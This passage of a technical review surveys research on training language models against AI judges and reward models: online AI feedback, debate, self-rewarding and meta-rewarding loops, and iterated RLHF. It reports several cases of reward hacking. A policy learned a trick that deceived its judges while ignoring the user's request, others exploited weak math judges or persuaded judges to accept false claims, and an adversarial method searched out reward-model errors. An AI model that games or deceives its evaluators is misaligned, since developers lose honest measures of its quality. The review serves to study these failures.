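The researchers also used the judge's instructions to fix a problem in initial experiments on helpfulness, where the policy tended to continue the conversation by itself and write a grateful reply from the user. This stopped after they told the judge to treat such answers as unhelpful. Meta had to collect new human comparisons to stop its characters from replying in English to Hindi speakers. With an AI judge, such a fix takes only a new sentence in the instructions, provided that someone notices the problem and the judge can recognise it.

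Warning a judge about a trick won't always work. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a policy that had learned to deceive its judge. They rewrote the judging instructions several times to describe the trick, but the trick still fooled a much larger judge.

### Which flaws reach human raters

Online AI feedback uses the AI judge's preferences at every update and never collects human ratings. As with a frozen reward model, training therefore exploits human raters only through flaws they share with the judge.

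Suppose the AI judge prefers the trained policy's answers to the starting policy's 80% of the time, human raters prefer them 70% of the time, and a careful measure of quality gives 62%. Then 18 percentage points of the AI judge's approval are unearned. Eight of those points carry over to people, and the other ten come from flaws in the AI judge that people don't share. The human ratings in Guo and colleagues' study correspond to the 70%. They show that much of the AI judge's approval carried over to people, but not how much of it the answers had earned.

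PaLM 2-L matched human preferences on 69 to 73% of pairs, about as often as human raters agree with one another. This doesn't establish that it is reliable in online training, because the agreement was measured on a fixed dataset, before any policy could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. If people and the judge both overrate confident answers, that shared bias also raises their agreement. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) notes that AI judges show biases even where their verdicts match people's.

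Judges that agree about equally well with a larger model can have very different effects in training. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned small Qwen3 models to imitate the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained policies against them. One judge had 14 billion parameters and gave its score immediately, while another had 4 billion and reasoned first. Their agreement with gpt-oss-120b was 88 and 86, respectively, where 100 is perfect. Policies trained against the first judge eventually got almost perfect scores from it, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Policies trained against the second scored well with both that judge and gpt-oss-120b.

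#### Length and position

The best-documented flaw that people and AI judges share is a preference for long answers. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) describes AI judges that choose longer answers even when shorter ones are clearer or more accurate, and Guo and colleagues say that human evaluators often prefer longer answers too. Their online policies wrote much longer answers than the other policies. But when Guo and colleagues grouped summaries by length, human raters still scored the online policy's higher within each group, so length can't fully explain its success. In the rerun by He and colleagues, answers on helpfulness more than doubled in length.

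AI judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position, and *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) notes that people do too. But the policy doesn't decide which answer comes first, so it can't learn to exploit this bias. It can exploit a bias that AI judges share with people only if the content of an answer can trigger that bias.

#### Flaws that people are less likely to share

AI judges often favour answers they wrote themselves. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), this self-preference is especially worrying because it can undermine evaluations. A policy might therefore gain approval by writing more like its judge, even when the two are separate models. People don't have this reason to prefer PaLM 2-L's style, although they may like it for others. The effect should be strongest when the policy judges its own answers.

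Liu and colleagues found that AI judges share a flaw that a policy can learn to exploit. The policies trained against reasoning judges seemed successful because gpt-oss-120b also gave them very high scores. But when the researchers read 100 answers from one of these policies, they found the same trick in all of them. The answers failed to do what the user asked and deceived the judge about what a good answer should contain. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training. The policy, a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters, scored 89.6% on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, higher than Gemini 2.5.

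The trick is a serious attack on AI judges, but human raters would probably have rejected the answers, since the researchers recognised the trick as soon as they read them. The scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 updates and then shot up, so a shorter run might have ended before the policy learned the trick.

It also means a second AI model isn't a fully independent check. Gemini Pro and GPT-4-Turbo evaluated many of the online policies above, and they may share flaws with the judges used in training. Guo and colleagues' main results are more convincing here because they come from human raters.

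#### Mathematics with a known answer

Mathematics problems allow a trustworthy measure of quality because a program can check the final answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used such checks to study how a policy exploits its judge. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge read each solution and decided whether the final answer was right, and training did not use the correct answers. The policy's accuracy rose to 72.6% and then declined while the judge's approval kept rising. The policy exploited an even weaker judge faster.

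Human raters might accept some of the same mistakes as AI judges. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that AI judges of school mathematics are easy to exploit when they get no examples or extra training, and that the policies exploited them with ordinary wrong solutions. A hurried rater could easily miss an error in a solution that looks normal. Showing these solutions to human raters would help to settle how much of the exploitation carries over to them.

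### Persuading a judge, alone and in debate

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to persuade an AI judge. The policy was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the judge was GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts about similar arguments. Each question was about a short story and had one right and one wrong answer. Only the policy could read the story, so the judge had to rely on the arguments and the quotations the policy chose.

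In the debates, two copies of the model defended different answers. In the other set-up, one model argued alone for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Training used two rounds of a modified DPO. Each round added 7,512 preference pairs from the latest model, then retrained the original model on all the pairs so far.

Both kinds of training made the model more persuasive. The final debater won 67% of its debates against other versions, compared with 31% for the starting model. When a model argued alone, the judge accepted its claim 36% of the time before training and 50% after. But the judge became more accurate only in the debates, by 4 percentage points.

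This allows a rough estimate of what the lone model had learned. Let $a$ be the share of true claims that the judge accepts and $b$ the share of false ones. Since half of the claims are false,

$$\text{approval} = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{a + (1-b)}{2}$$

If approval rises by 14 points and accuracy stays the same, $a$ and $b$ must both rise by 14 points. The judge therefore accepted false claims about 14 points more often. Some of this increase may reflect reduced bias against the model's arguments. Arnesen and colleagues suspect that the judge was biased against the starting model's arguments partly because they differed from those it was trained on.

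The models also argued differently after training. Debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. Lone models quoted 70% fewer, though this result is barely significant. In their second speech, lone models mostly repeated quotations from their first.

Arnesen and colleagues then had GPT-4o, without special training, judge the same models. Across versions of the model, the win rates under GPT-4o and under the training judge had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for models arguing alone. Arguing alone therefore seems to teach more tricks that work only on the training judge. Fewer of these tricks should carry over to people, but that remains a guess because the test included no human judges.

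Debate probably helped mainly by showing the judge both sides. Across all versions, the judge was right in 77% of debates and in 68% of cases where it read one model arguing alone. It was right 75% of the time when it read two such arguments side by side, each written without knowledge of the other.

Kenton and colleagues got a similar benefit from debate in a much longer search. They added a critic that argued against each solution before the judge decided, and trained the same policy to write the solutions and criticize them. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a policy trained with the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed close to its peak, and the judge remained reliable for much longer.

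But the critic can exploit the judge too. In early experiments, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which prevented this but sometimes left too little room to explain an error.

### A stronger judge consulted sparingly

A judge may be too slow or expensive to consult at every update. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained policies against a cheap AI judge, the proxy, and periodically corrected it with feedback from a stronger model, the expert. The expert stood in for a human specialist. It wrote detailed critiques of fresh answers from the policy and scored each answer out of 100.

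In one experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories, with another copy of Qwen3-8B as the proxy and Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points. The table shows how much of this gain the cheaper methods achieved.

| How the expert corrected the proxy | Expert judgements | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | a few checks on when to stop | 8% |
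| New written grading rules in each round | about 3,000 | up to 35% |
| Fine-tuning on small batches | 3,000 at first, then 1,500 per round | about 80% |
| Fine-tuning on medium batches | 9,000 at first, then 4,500 per round | about 80% |
| Fine-tuning on large batches | 20,000 at first, then 10,000 per round | 100% |
| Direct training on the expert's scores | roughly 150,000 | 100% by definition |

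In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment research, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. Fine-tuning the proxy on 3,000 judgements at first, then on 1,500 more every 250 updates, was enough to achieve the full gain. New grading rules did no better than the uncorrected proxy, which already achieved 39%.

The critiques mattered a great deal. When the proxy for stories learned only to predict the expert's scores, the policy began to overoptimise within 200 updates of every correction, even with the large batches. Carefully selecting answers for the expert made no clear difference, at least for writing grading rules and choosing examples. Selecting uncertain pairs did help Yang and colleagues, but they used the pairs to train the policy directly.

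Ye and Benton also tested whether the later rounds had improved the proxy itself. They trained a new policy from scratch against the proxy from each round. The first proxy, which had learned only from the starting policy's answers, didn't produce the full gain, but those from the second and third rounds did. All the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on ordinary early answers, but the later ones were better at judging the kind of answers a policy writes after hundreds of updates. The later proxies had also learned from more data, so training on fresh answers may not explain all of the improvement.

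A policy with 100% of the gain won as much of the expert's approval as a directly trained policy did, with a third or a tenth of the judgements. But the expert also measured the gain, so nobody knows whether the stories or plans were equally good. The simulated rater of Asghari and colleagues has the same problem. If the expert overrates a certain style of story, a well-corrected proxy may pass that preference on to the policy too.

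Even the run with small batches would be a lot of work for human experts. It used about a twentieth of the 150,000 judgements, or roughly 7,500. If a person needed 20 minutes to read a story and write a critique, 7,500 judgements would take 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work.

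## Models that judge their own answers

In the loops described so far, a judge changes only when developers retrain it or rewrite its instructions. A self-rewarding model scores its own answers. Each round of training changes the model's weights, so it can also change how the model judges, even if nobody intended that.

### Self-rewarding with Llama 2

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and data from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people wrote and ranked answers. They used 3,200 good answers to teach the model to answer and 1,630 examples to teach it to judge. To make the judging examples, they had an early version of the model write a justification and a score for each human answer, then kept the ones whose scores matched the human rankings.

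The resulting model, $M_1$, then entered a loop:

1. A separate, fixed chat model writes new prompts in the style of the seed data.
2. The latest self-rewarding model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer three times, and the researchers average the scores. A written rubric gives one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, unless they tie, and the model trains on the pairs with DPO.

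$M_2$ was trained on 3,964 pairs that $M_1$ judged, and $M_3$ on 6,942 pairs that $M_2$ judged. $M_1$ is the first of the paper's three iterations, so only two rounds used the model's own judgments.

| Version | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M_1$ | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 | 60.3% |
| $M_2$ | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 | 59.3% |
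| $M_3$ | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 | 57.7% |

The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, doubled, but the answers also became twice as long, and the win rates aren't corrected for length. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and later versions again did better. Both GPT-4 and the researchers may have preferred the later answers because they were longer.

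The rise in judging accuracy is more surprising, because the pairs contained answers to ordinary requests and almost nothing resembling judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions better also follows a rubric better. However, they measured agreement on answers that people had written. A judge could improve on those while getting worse at scoring its own, increasingly long answers, as it has to do in the loop.

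The seed data and the rubric also strongly affect how the model judges. Without the 1,630 judging examples, the model gave nearly every answer a 4, so the two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 pairs with different scores. With a different five-point rubric, a model without judge training agreed with human rankings 26.6% of the time instead of 65.1%. Developers therefore still control part of the judge. The rubric's wording stays fixed from round to round, but how the model applies it can change.

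### A length preference over three rounds

If the judge is fixed, a policy can raise its scores only by changing its answers. When a model judges itself, its scores can also rise because its judging has become more lenient or its biases have changed. A bias in the first version's judging may fade as the model learns to apply the rubric more carefully. It may stay the same, since DPO trains the model on answers and not on verdicts. It may also grow, if a model that has learned to write long answers also starts to score long answers higher.

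Suppose every answer is either long or short, all are equally good, and the starting policy writes long ones 20% of the time. The judge follows the Bradley-Terry model and adds $b = 0.1$ points to long answers, so it prefers the long answer in 52.5% of pairs that contain one of each. Few people would notice such a small preference. Suppose also that $\beta = 0.1$ and that each round uses the latest policy as its reference and reaches the optimal solution. The log-odds of a long answer then rise by $b/\beta$ in each round, which is 1 in the first round.

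| The judge's bias after each round | Its preference for long answers in round 3 | Long answers after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 50.6% | 40% | 53% | 59% |
| Stays the same | 52.5% | 40% | 65% | 83% |
| Doubles | 59.9% | 40% | 83% | 99.6% |

Real training wouldn't reach these figures, but the first row shows that correcting the judge doesn't correct the policy. The judge's bias has almost disappeared by the third round, yet long answers are three times as common as at the start, because nothing in the later rounds favours short ones. All three rows are identical in the first round, so a developer who had run only one round couldn't tell which kind of loop it was.

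In the Llama 2 experiment, answers became 42% longer in the first self-judged round and 64% longer in the second. A growing bias towards length could explain the larger increase, but so could the second round's 75% more preference pairs. One could separate the two explanations by having $M_1$ and $M_2$ score the same model-written answers and checking whether $M_2$ favours length more.

### Training the judge on its own verdicts

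*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports a test close to this one. Its method also trains the model to judge, using a third role called the meta-judge. The model writes seven answers per prompt and scores each of them eleven times. Acting as meta-judge, it then takes the answer whose scores vary most, compares its own written judgements of that answer in pairs, and picks the more accurate one in each pair. DPO then trains the model on the preferred answers and judgements together.

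The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ran four rounds, and compared the method with plain self-rewarding. Both versions limited length by choosing the shortest of the answers with nearly the top score.

| Length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Meta-rewarding | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

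Average response length stayed close to 2,000 characters with and without judge training, so a simple rule for choosing pairs can prevent the growth in length seen with Llama 2. The final Arena-Hard scores were 29.1% with judge training and 27.3% without it, each with a margin of error of about 2 points, so the advantage of training the judge is less certain on this benchmark.

At first the meta-judge preferred the judgement that gave the higher score 63% of the time, and one round later it did so 98% of the time. The model was in effect learning that generous judgements are accurate. When the researchers had successive versions of the model score the same set of answers from the starting model, the average score rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds, an increase that came entirely from the change in the judge. The meta-judge also became more inclined to pick whichever judgement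 came first. The recipe trains the judge only in the first two rounds, and the paper says that this position bias hindered further improvement in the third.

Leniency alone doesn't harm DPO, which uses only the order of the scores. If the judge added half a point to every score, the pairs would stay the same. But scores are capped at 5, so a lenient judge gives good and very good answers the same score. The model's fractional scores, such as 4.75 and 4.9, partly avoided this, although the rubric asks for whole points.

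The judge probably didn't get much better at ordinary comparisons. On 170 pairs where GPT-4 had a consistent preference, the starting model agreed with GPT-4 56.0% of the time, the final self-rewarding model 53.0%, and the final meta-rewarding model 57.4%, with a standard error of almost 4 points. When each model instead picked the answers it rated highest and lowest out of seven, GPT-4 agreed with both final models about 64% of the time, up from 56% for the starting model. Agreement with human rankings improved early on but didn't stay higher. Even so, win rates rose in every round, probably because much of the noise in thousands of verdicts averages out.

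### Where the loops stall

Self-rewarding loops tend to stop improving after a few rounds, and some get worse. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways for a model to judge its own answers. One uses a written rubric, as above. The other, called DICE, uses the implicit reward $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ that any DPO-trained policy already contains. Both started from models trained with one round of DPO on UltraFeedback, whose preference labels come from GPT-4. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

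| Model and judge | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, rubric | 18.2% | 20.3% | 21.8% | 16.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, implicit reward | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 20.6% |
| Zephyr-7B, rubric | 12.7% | 15.4% | 14.1% | 14.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, implicit reward | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | 14.0% |

After three rounds with the rubric, Llama-3's length-corrected win rate was lower than the one another group had published for the starting model. Its uncorrected win rate fell less, from 22.4% to 19.8%, which suggests that longer answers hid part of the decline. Chen and colleagues used the same prompts in every round and suspect that new prompts would have helped. They also think that whole-number scores from 0 to 5 are too coarse to separate good answers.

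The implicit reward was a reasonable judge at first. On 500 pairs of the model's own answers, it matched GPT-4o's preference 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data. But the reward for each round comes from the change that the policy made in the round before:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{t-1}}{\pi_{t-2}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi_t \propto \pi_{t-1}\, e^{r_t/\beta} = \pi_{t-1} \cdot \frac{\pi_{t-1}}{\pi_{t-2}}$$

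If every round reached its ideal solution, training would repeat the first step. Each round would push the policy equally far again toward whatever it had learned from GPT-4's verdicts, including any mistakes, and the policy would learn nothing new about which answers are better. In the length example, the bias would stay the same.

DICE adds two corrections that interrupt this repetition. The first is a penalty per character. Without it, the winning answers under the implicit reward were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. The penalty reduced the difference to −21 and raised Zephyr's first-round score from 13.3% to 18.9%. Doubling the penalty lowered the score to 14.4% and made answers a third as long as they were with no penalty. The second correction mixes in pairs from UltraFeedback, which are GPT-4's earlier judgments of other models' answers, so they pull the policy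 back towards the preferences it first learned without adding a round of outside feedback. Zephyr did best when these pairs made up half of the data, and Llama-3 when they made up a tenth.

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes another reason for stalling. As the model improves, its worst answers improve too. Over four rounds with Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores for preferred and rejected answers shrank by a factor of nine. The DPO gradient is a weight multiplied by the difference between the change to the model that would make the preferred answer more likely and the change that would make the rejected answer more likely. If the two answers are almost the same, that difference is close to zero, so the gradient is small however large the weight.

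### Anchors, consistency checks and single steps

In their remedy, the starting model and the current one each write seven answers to every prompt, and the lowest-scoring of the fourteen becomes the rejected answer. A temporary model trained on these pairs then writes seven more candidates for the preferred answer. Two rounds of this reached a length-corrected win rate of 27.9%, while four rounds of plain self-rewarding, with a similar amount of computing, reached 19.9%. Four rounds with only the change to rejected answers reached 25.7%, so that change provided most of the gain.

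The anchors keep the answers distinct but don't make the judge more stable, since the current model still gives all the scores. They may even strengthen its biases. In Roe and colleagues' experiments, pairing the latest model's answers with the original model's made odd traits grow from round to round. The starting model's answers here averaged 1,324 characters and the final model's 2,063, so anchored pairs probably often taught the model that longer is better, even where length didn't affect the verdict. Self-preference also becomes a risk, because a judge that favours its own style can act on that preference only when the candidates differ in style, and here half of them come from an older model.

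Another approach checks whether the model's judgements agree with each other. A DPO-trained model can judge answers either by being prompted to act as a judge or through its implicit reward. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found that under plain self-rewarding the two often disagree about the same pair. Training them to be consistent produced a high level of agreement, which kept rising over the rounds. Such training should remove verdicts that depend on chance or on the exact wording of the judging prompt. It can't remove preferences that both share, and they probably share many because they come from the same weights.

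In mathematics the judge's task can be made smaller. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had the model write six candidates for each next step of a solution and compare them two at a time. The best step continues the solution, and the best and worst form a preference pair. Because the benchmarks have known answers, the results measure quality and not approval. These are average accuracies on six benchmarks:

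| Qwen2.5-Math model and what it judges | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ | $M_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, whole solutions | 51.9% | 50.2% | 51.1% | 53.1% |
| 7B, single steps | 51.3% | 53.8% | 54.2% | 55.7% |
| 72B, whole solutions | 57.1% | 58.7% | 58.5% | 55.8% |
| 72B, single steps | 55.9% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 60.6% |

When the larger model judged whole solutions, its sharp drop in the last round came entirely from two small competition tests, where it solved six fewer problems out of 70. Its results on the other four tests hardly changed. The steady gains from judging single steps are more convincing, though this loop started with more outside help. Its roughly 4,200 judging examples came from OpenAI's o1 and from a reward model trained on a public dataset of labelled solution steps.

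The evidence is mixed on whether an outside judge works better than self-judging. Wang and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter external judge did about as well as self-judging and a 13-billion-parameter one did better. In the first training round in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, a 34-billion-parameter reward model did worse than the model's own judgments, possibly because it favoured longer answers.

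### A theory of why self-rewarding works

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer what they describe as the first rigorous guarantees for the method. They replace the rubric with a much simpler reward, the model's own log-probability for an answer, $r_t = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$. With a KL penalty $\beta$ and the latest policy as reference, the ideal update is

$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t\, e^{\log \pi_t/\beta} = \pi_t^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

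With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 40% | 46% | 58% | 73% |
| Answer B | 35% | 36% | 34% | 25% |
| Answer C | 25% | 18% | 9% | 2% |

The policy grows steadily more confident in the answer it already favoured. This improves it if A is right, since it now gives the right answer 73% of the time, but makes it worse if B is right. The ranking of the two answers never changes, because the policy gets no outside information.

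The theorem bounds how often the final policy still lacks confidence in its own favourite. Let $n$ be the number of pairs per round, $T$ the number of rounds, and $\kappa_0$ the average of one divided by the starting probability of the favourite answer, which is 2.5 in the example. Let $c$ be the lowest probability that any favourite has in any round, and $\gamma$ the smallest gap in log-probability between a favourite and its closest rival. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the favourite's probability is at most $1-\delta$ is no more than

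$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left( \frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\;\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2} \right)$$

The second term contains the starting model's influence and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues therefore conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model, where a single round may fail. Their definitions weaken this conclusion. Since $c$ is the minimum over all prompts and rounds, including the start, $\kappa_0$ can't be larger than $1/c$. The second term is therefore never larger than the first, so adding rounds can at most halve the bound.

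The other assumptions are also hard to meet for long answers. Even if a model gives the most likely continuation a 90% chance at each of 100 word pieces, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.003%. With $c$ that small, the bound is useless unless $n$ is very large. The theory also assumes that the ideal policy lies within the class of models considered.

More importantly, the guarantee covers a model's confidence in its answers, not their quality. Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds don't train toward any external preference. Self-rewarding with a rubric might work partly by the same sharpening, if models give high scores to the answers they would most readily write. But the theorem doesn't cover a judge that reads an answer and finds fault with it, or drift in such a judge. A policy that nearly always gives the same answer also meets the theorem's definition of success, yet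 Wang and colleagues found that similar answers bring preference training to a halt.

### Many rounds with itself, none with people

The experiments with rubrics and implicit rewards ran only two to four self-judged rounds, but many more are possible because the judge is always available and needs only computing time. People judge in at most one round, the seed rankings, which they made before the policy had written anything. Training can therefore exploit people's weaknesses only where the judge shares them, as with a separate AI judge.

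In practice, the loops still relied partly on outside judges. Yuan and colleagues saved the model every 200 steps and used Claude 2 to compare each version with the previous one and decide when to stop. Chen and colleagues chose their settings based on results from AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. These judges didn't label any training pairs, but their verdicts helped decide which policies were kept, and a loop without them might go wrong sooner.

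Attack strength needs a more careful definition when the judge changes during training. Suppose the final model, acting as judge, prefers its own answers to the starting model's 80% of the time. The starting model, acting as judge, prefers the final model's answers 68% of the time, and a trustworthy measure gives 60%. The final model's judgment is then 20 points too favorable, with 8 points due to flaws the starting judge already had and 12 due to changes in the judge. None of these experiments seems to have reported all three figures, though the first two would require no human work.

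Freezing the judge removes the 12 points but leaves the 8. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) adjusted a judge's scores once, on answers from four other models, then froze the judge and trained Qwen3-1.7B against it on questions with known answers. The gap between the judge's scores and actual correctness stayed flat even though the policy's answers kept changing. But each run covered only 25,600 answers, and in Anthropic's early experiments two frozen reward models began to disagree only after about 150,000.

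## What repeated rounds do to reward-model errors

A frozen reward model does not drift, but its errors remain however many answers it scores. Most of the semi-online experiments described earlier used one, so their extra rounds gave the policy more chances to exploit errors that nobody corrected. To correct a reward model, developers have to collect new ratings of the policy's latest answers from the raters it imitates, then retrain it. Researchers still disagree about whether this mostly removes errors or mostly replaces them with others.

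### How a round repairs a reward model

Suppose a reward model overrates answers that cite an invented study, while its raters dislike them. The starting policy writes such answers 0.1% of the time. Among 1,000 pairs of its answers, about two contain exactly one such answer, which is too few for the reward model to learn that raters object. Training against this reward model then raises the rate to 30%. If raters now compare 1,000 new pairs, about 420 contain exactly one such answer, and raters prefer the other answer in nearly all of them. After retraining on these comparisons, the reward model no longer overrates invented studies, so the next policy can get undeserved high scores only through a different error.

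Repeated rounds are better at correcting scores that are too high than scores that are too low. The policy learns to write answers the reward model overrates, so raters only have to judge what it writes to expose the error. But if the reward model wrongly gives short answers low scores, the policy stops writing them. Raters then see few or none, so the error can persist through any number of rounds. The exploration bonuses described earlier can help.

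Each repair should also bring a smaller gain than the last. In Gao and colleagues' formula, the benefit of $k$ rounds is proportional to $\log k$, so the second round adds 0.69 units, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29. They expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds, when each stage becomes too short.

### Four rounds with a simulated rater

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the first systematic study of this loop in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Like Coste and colleagues, they used a gold reward model as the simulated rater. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million.

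In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one. The researchers trained a new proxy on these choices, then trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for all but one version, which used four. The KL penalty did almost nothing to prevent overoptimisation, since a divergence of 200 lowered the policy's reward by only 0.02 points.

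In the first round, the gold score dropped sharply once the KL divergence passed about 200, and fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score even at high divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. Most versions improved little after the third round, and all of them still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

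Average scores can hide errors on the few answers that a proxy scores highest, and those answers matter most in training. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the distribution of proxy scores with that of gold scores. In every round, the two distributions moved closer together at first and then apart again at high KL divergence, most rapidly in the first round. This comparison can still miss errors, because two reward models that rank the same answers in opposite orders can have identical score distributions.

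The first proxy was probably poor, which left a lot of room for improvement. It was trained on 1,000 comparisons, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance. A company that starts with 100,000 comparisons might see a smaller improvement.

### More labels or better-placed ones

Wolf and colleagues tried three ways of using the comparisons from earlier rounds, each time restarting the policy from the original model.

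| Data for the reward model | Comparisons in round 1 | Comparisons in round 4 | Result in round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 | 1,000 | no collapse |
| Equal samples from all rounds | 1,000 | 1,000 | no collapse, slightly higher gold score |
| Everything so far | 1,000 | 4,000 | no collapse, highest gold score |

The first two rows are the best evidence for the repair mechanism. The fourth proxy was trained on no more comparisons than the first, yet the policy no longer collapsed, so the choice of answers to compare must matter. Pooling all the comparisons worked better still, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Some of that gain may come from having four times as much data. The study did not include a single round with 4,000 comparisons of the starting policy's answers, which would have shown how much.

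More data certainly helps without any extra rounds. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured the share of a policy's gain in proxy score that a gold score doesn't support:

$$\text{unsupported share} = 1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold score}}{\text{gain in proxy score}}$$

With best-of-64 selection, this share was 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs, 25% for those trained on 20,000 and 17% for those trained on 80,000. All the pairs came from starting policies.

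Pooling makes every round of reward-model training longer, so Wolf and colleagues also looked for less compute-intensive ways to keep what earlier proxies had learned. They averaged the proxies' scores, took the lowest score, or averaged the proxies' weights. At 70 million parameters, none of these clearly beat using the latest proxy alone. At 160 million, averaging the scores and taking the lowest were both doing nearly as well as pooling the data by the fourth round.

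### Restarting the policy

The choice of starting weights mattered at least as much as the data. Restarting every round from the original model was the safest option. When each policy continued from the last one, it overoptimised again in the second round and didn't recover. Its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

A better reward model can't easily fix such a policy. Reinforcement learning strengthens good answers that the policy happens to write, and long training had made its answers much less varied. If the policy writes a good kind of answer once in a million attempts and a round samples 100,000 answers, the round has only about a 10% chance of including one for the reward model to score.

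Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise, starting each round from weights partway between the last round's initial and final policies. Results improved steadily on average, and more so with larger proxies, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover. Restarting also has a drawback, since it discards what the last policy learned, except for what the reward model retains.

These results don't refute the formula of Gao and colleagues, which describes a policy that keeps training and gets a new reward model after each short stage. In the version that continued from the last policy, every stage lasted 6,000 steps, long enough to ruin the policy before it got its first new reward model. Ending each stage earlier might have made it much safer to continue from the last policy.

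Wolf and colleagues also considered whether the loop must eventually settle. An existing theorem covers models that change the data they later learn from. It guarantees convergence if, among other conditions, a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Preference training can easily break that condition. Under the ideal policy, raising one answer's reward by $\Delta$ multiplies its odds against another answer by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. An increase of 0.01 points therefore multiplies the odds by $e^{100}$ with this study's penalty of $\beta = 0.0001$, but only by about 1.1 with $\beta = 0.1$. When the penalty is weak, a slight correction to the reward model can produce a completely different policy, which can then find new errors in the reward model.

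### Searching for errors on purpose

An ordinary policy finds a reward model's errors only as a by-product of seeking high scores. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to look for them. It earned its reward for answers that the target reward model scored above the starting policy's average and a second reward model scored very low:

$$R_{\text{attack}} = R_1 - \lambda R_2 \quad \text{if } R_1 \text{ is above the average}$$

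Here $R_1$ is the target's score and $R_2$ is the second model's. $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12, so a bad score from the second model far outweighed a good one from the target. Answers below the average received a lower reward than any answer above it.

In a test with a gold model, an attack counted as a success if the target scored the answer above average while the gold score was at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. The deliberate search succeeded on all 128 test prompts, with four attempts at each. An ordinary policy trained for three times as long as was best for its quality succeeded on 1.3%. Most of its answers were still good, with quirks such as too much formatting.

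They then attacked three leading public reward models of the time and asked people which answer in each pair was better. The table shows how often people disagreed with the reward model, based on 50 pairs per method.

| Reward model | Overoptimised policy | Deliberate search |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 24% | 83% |
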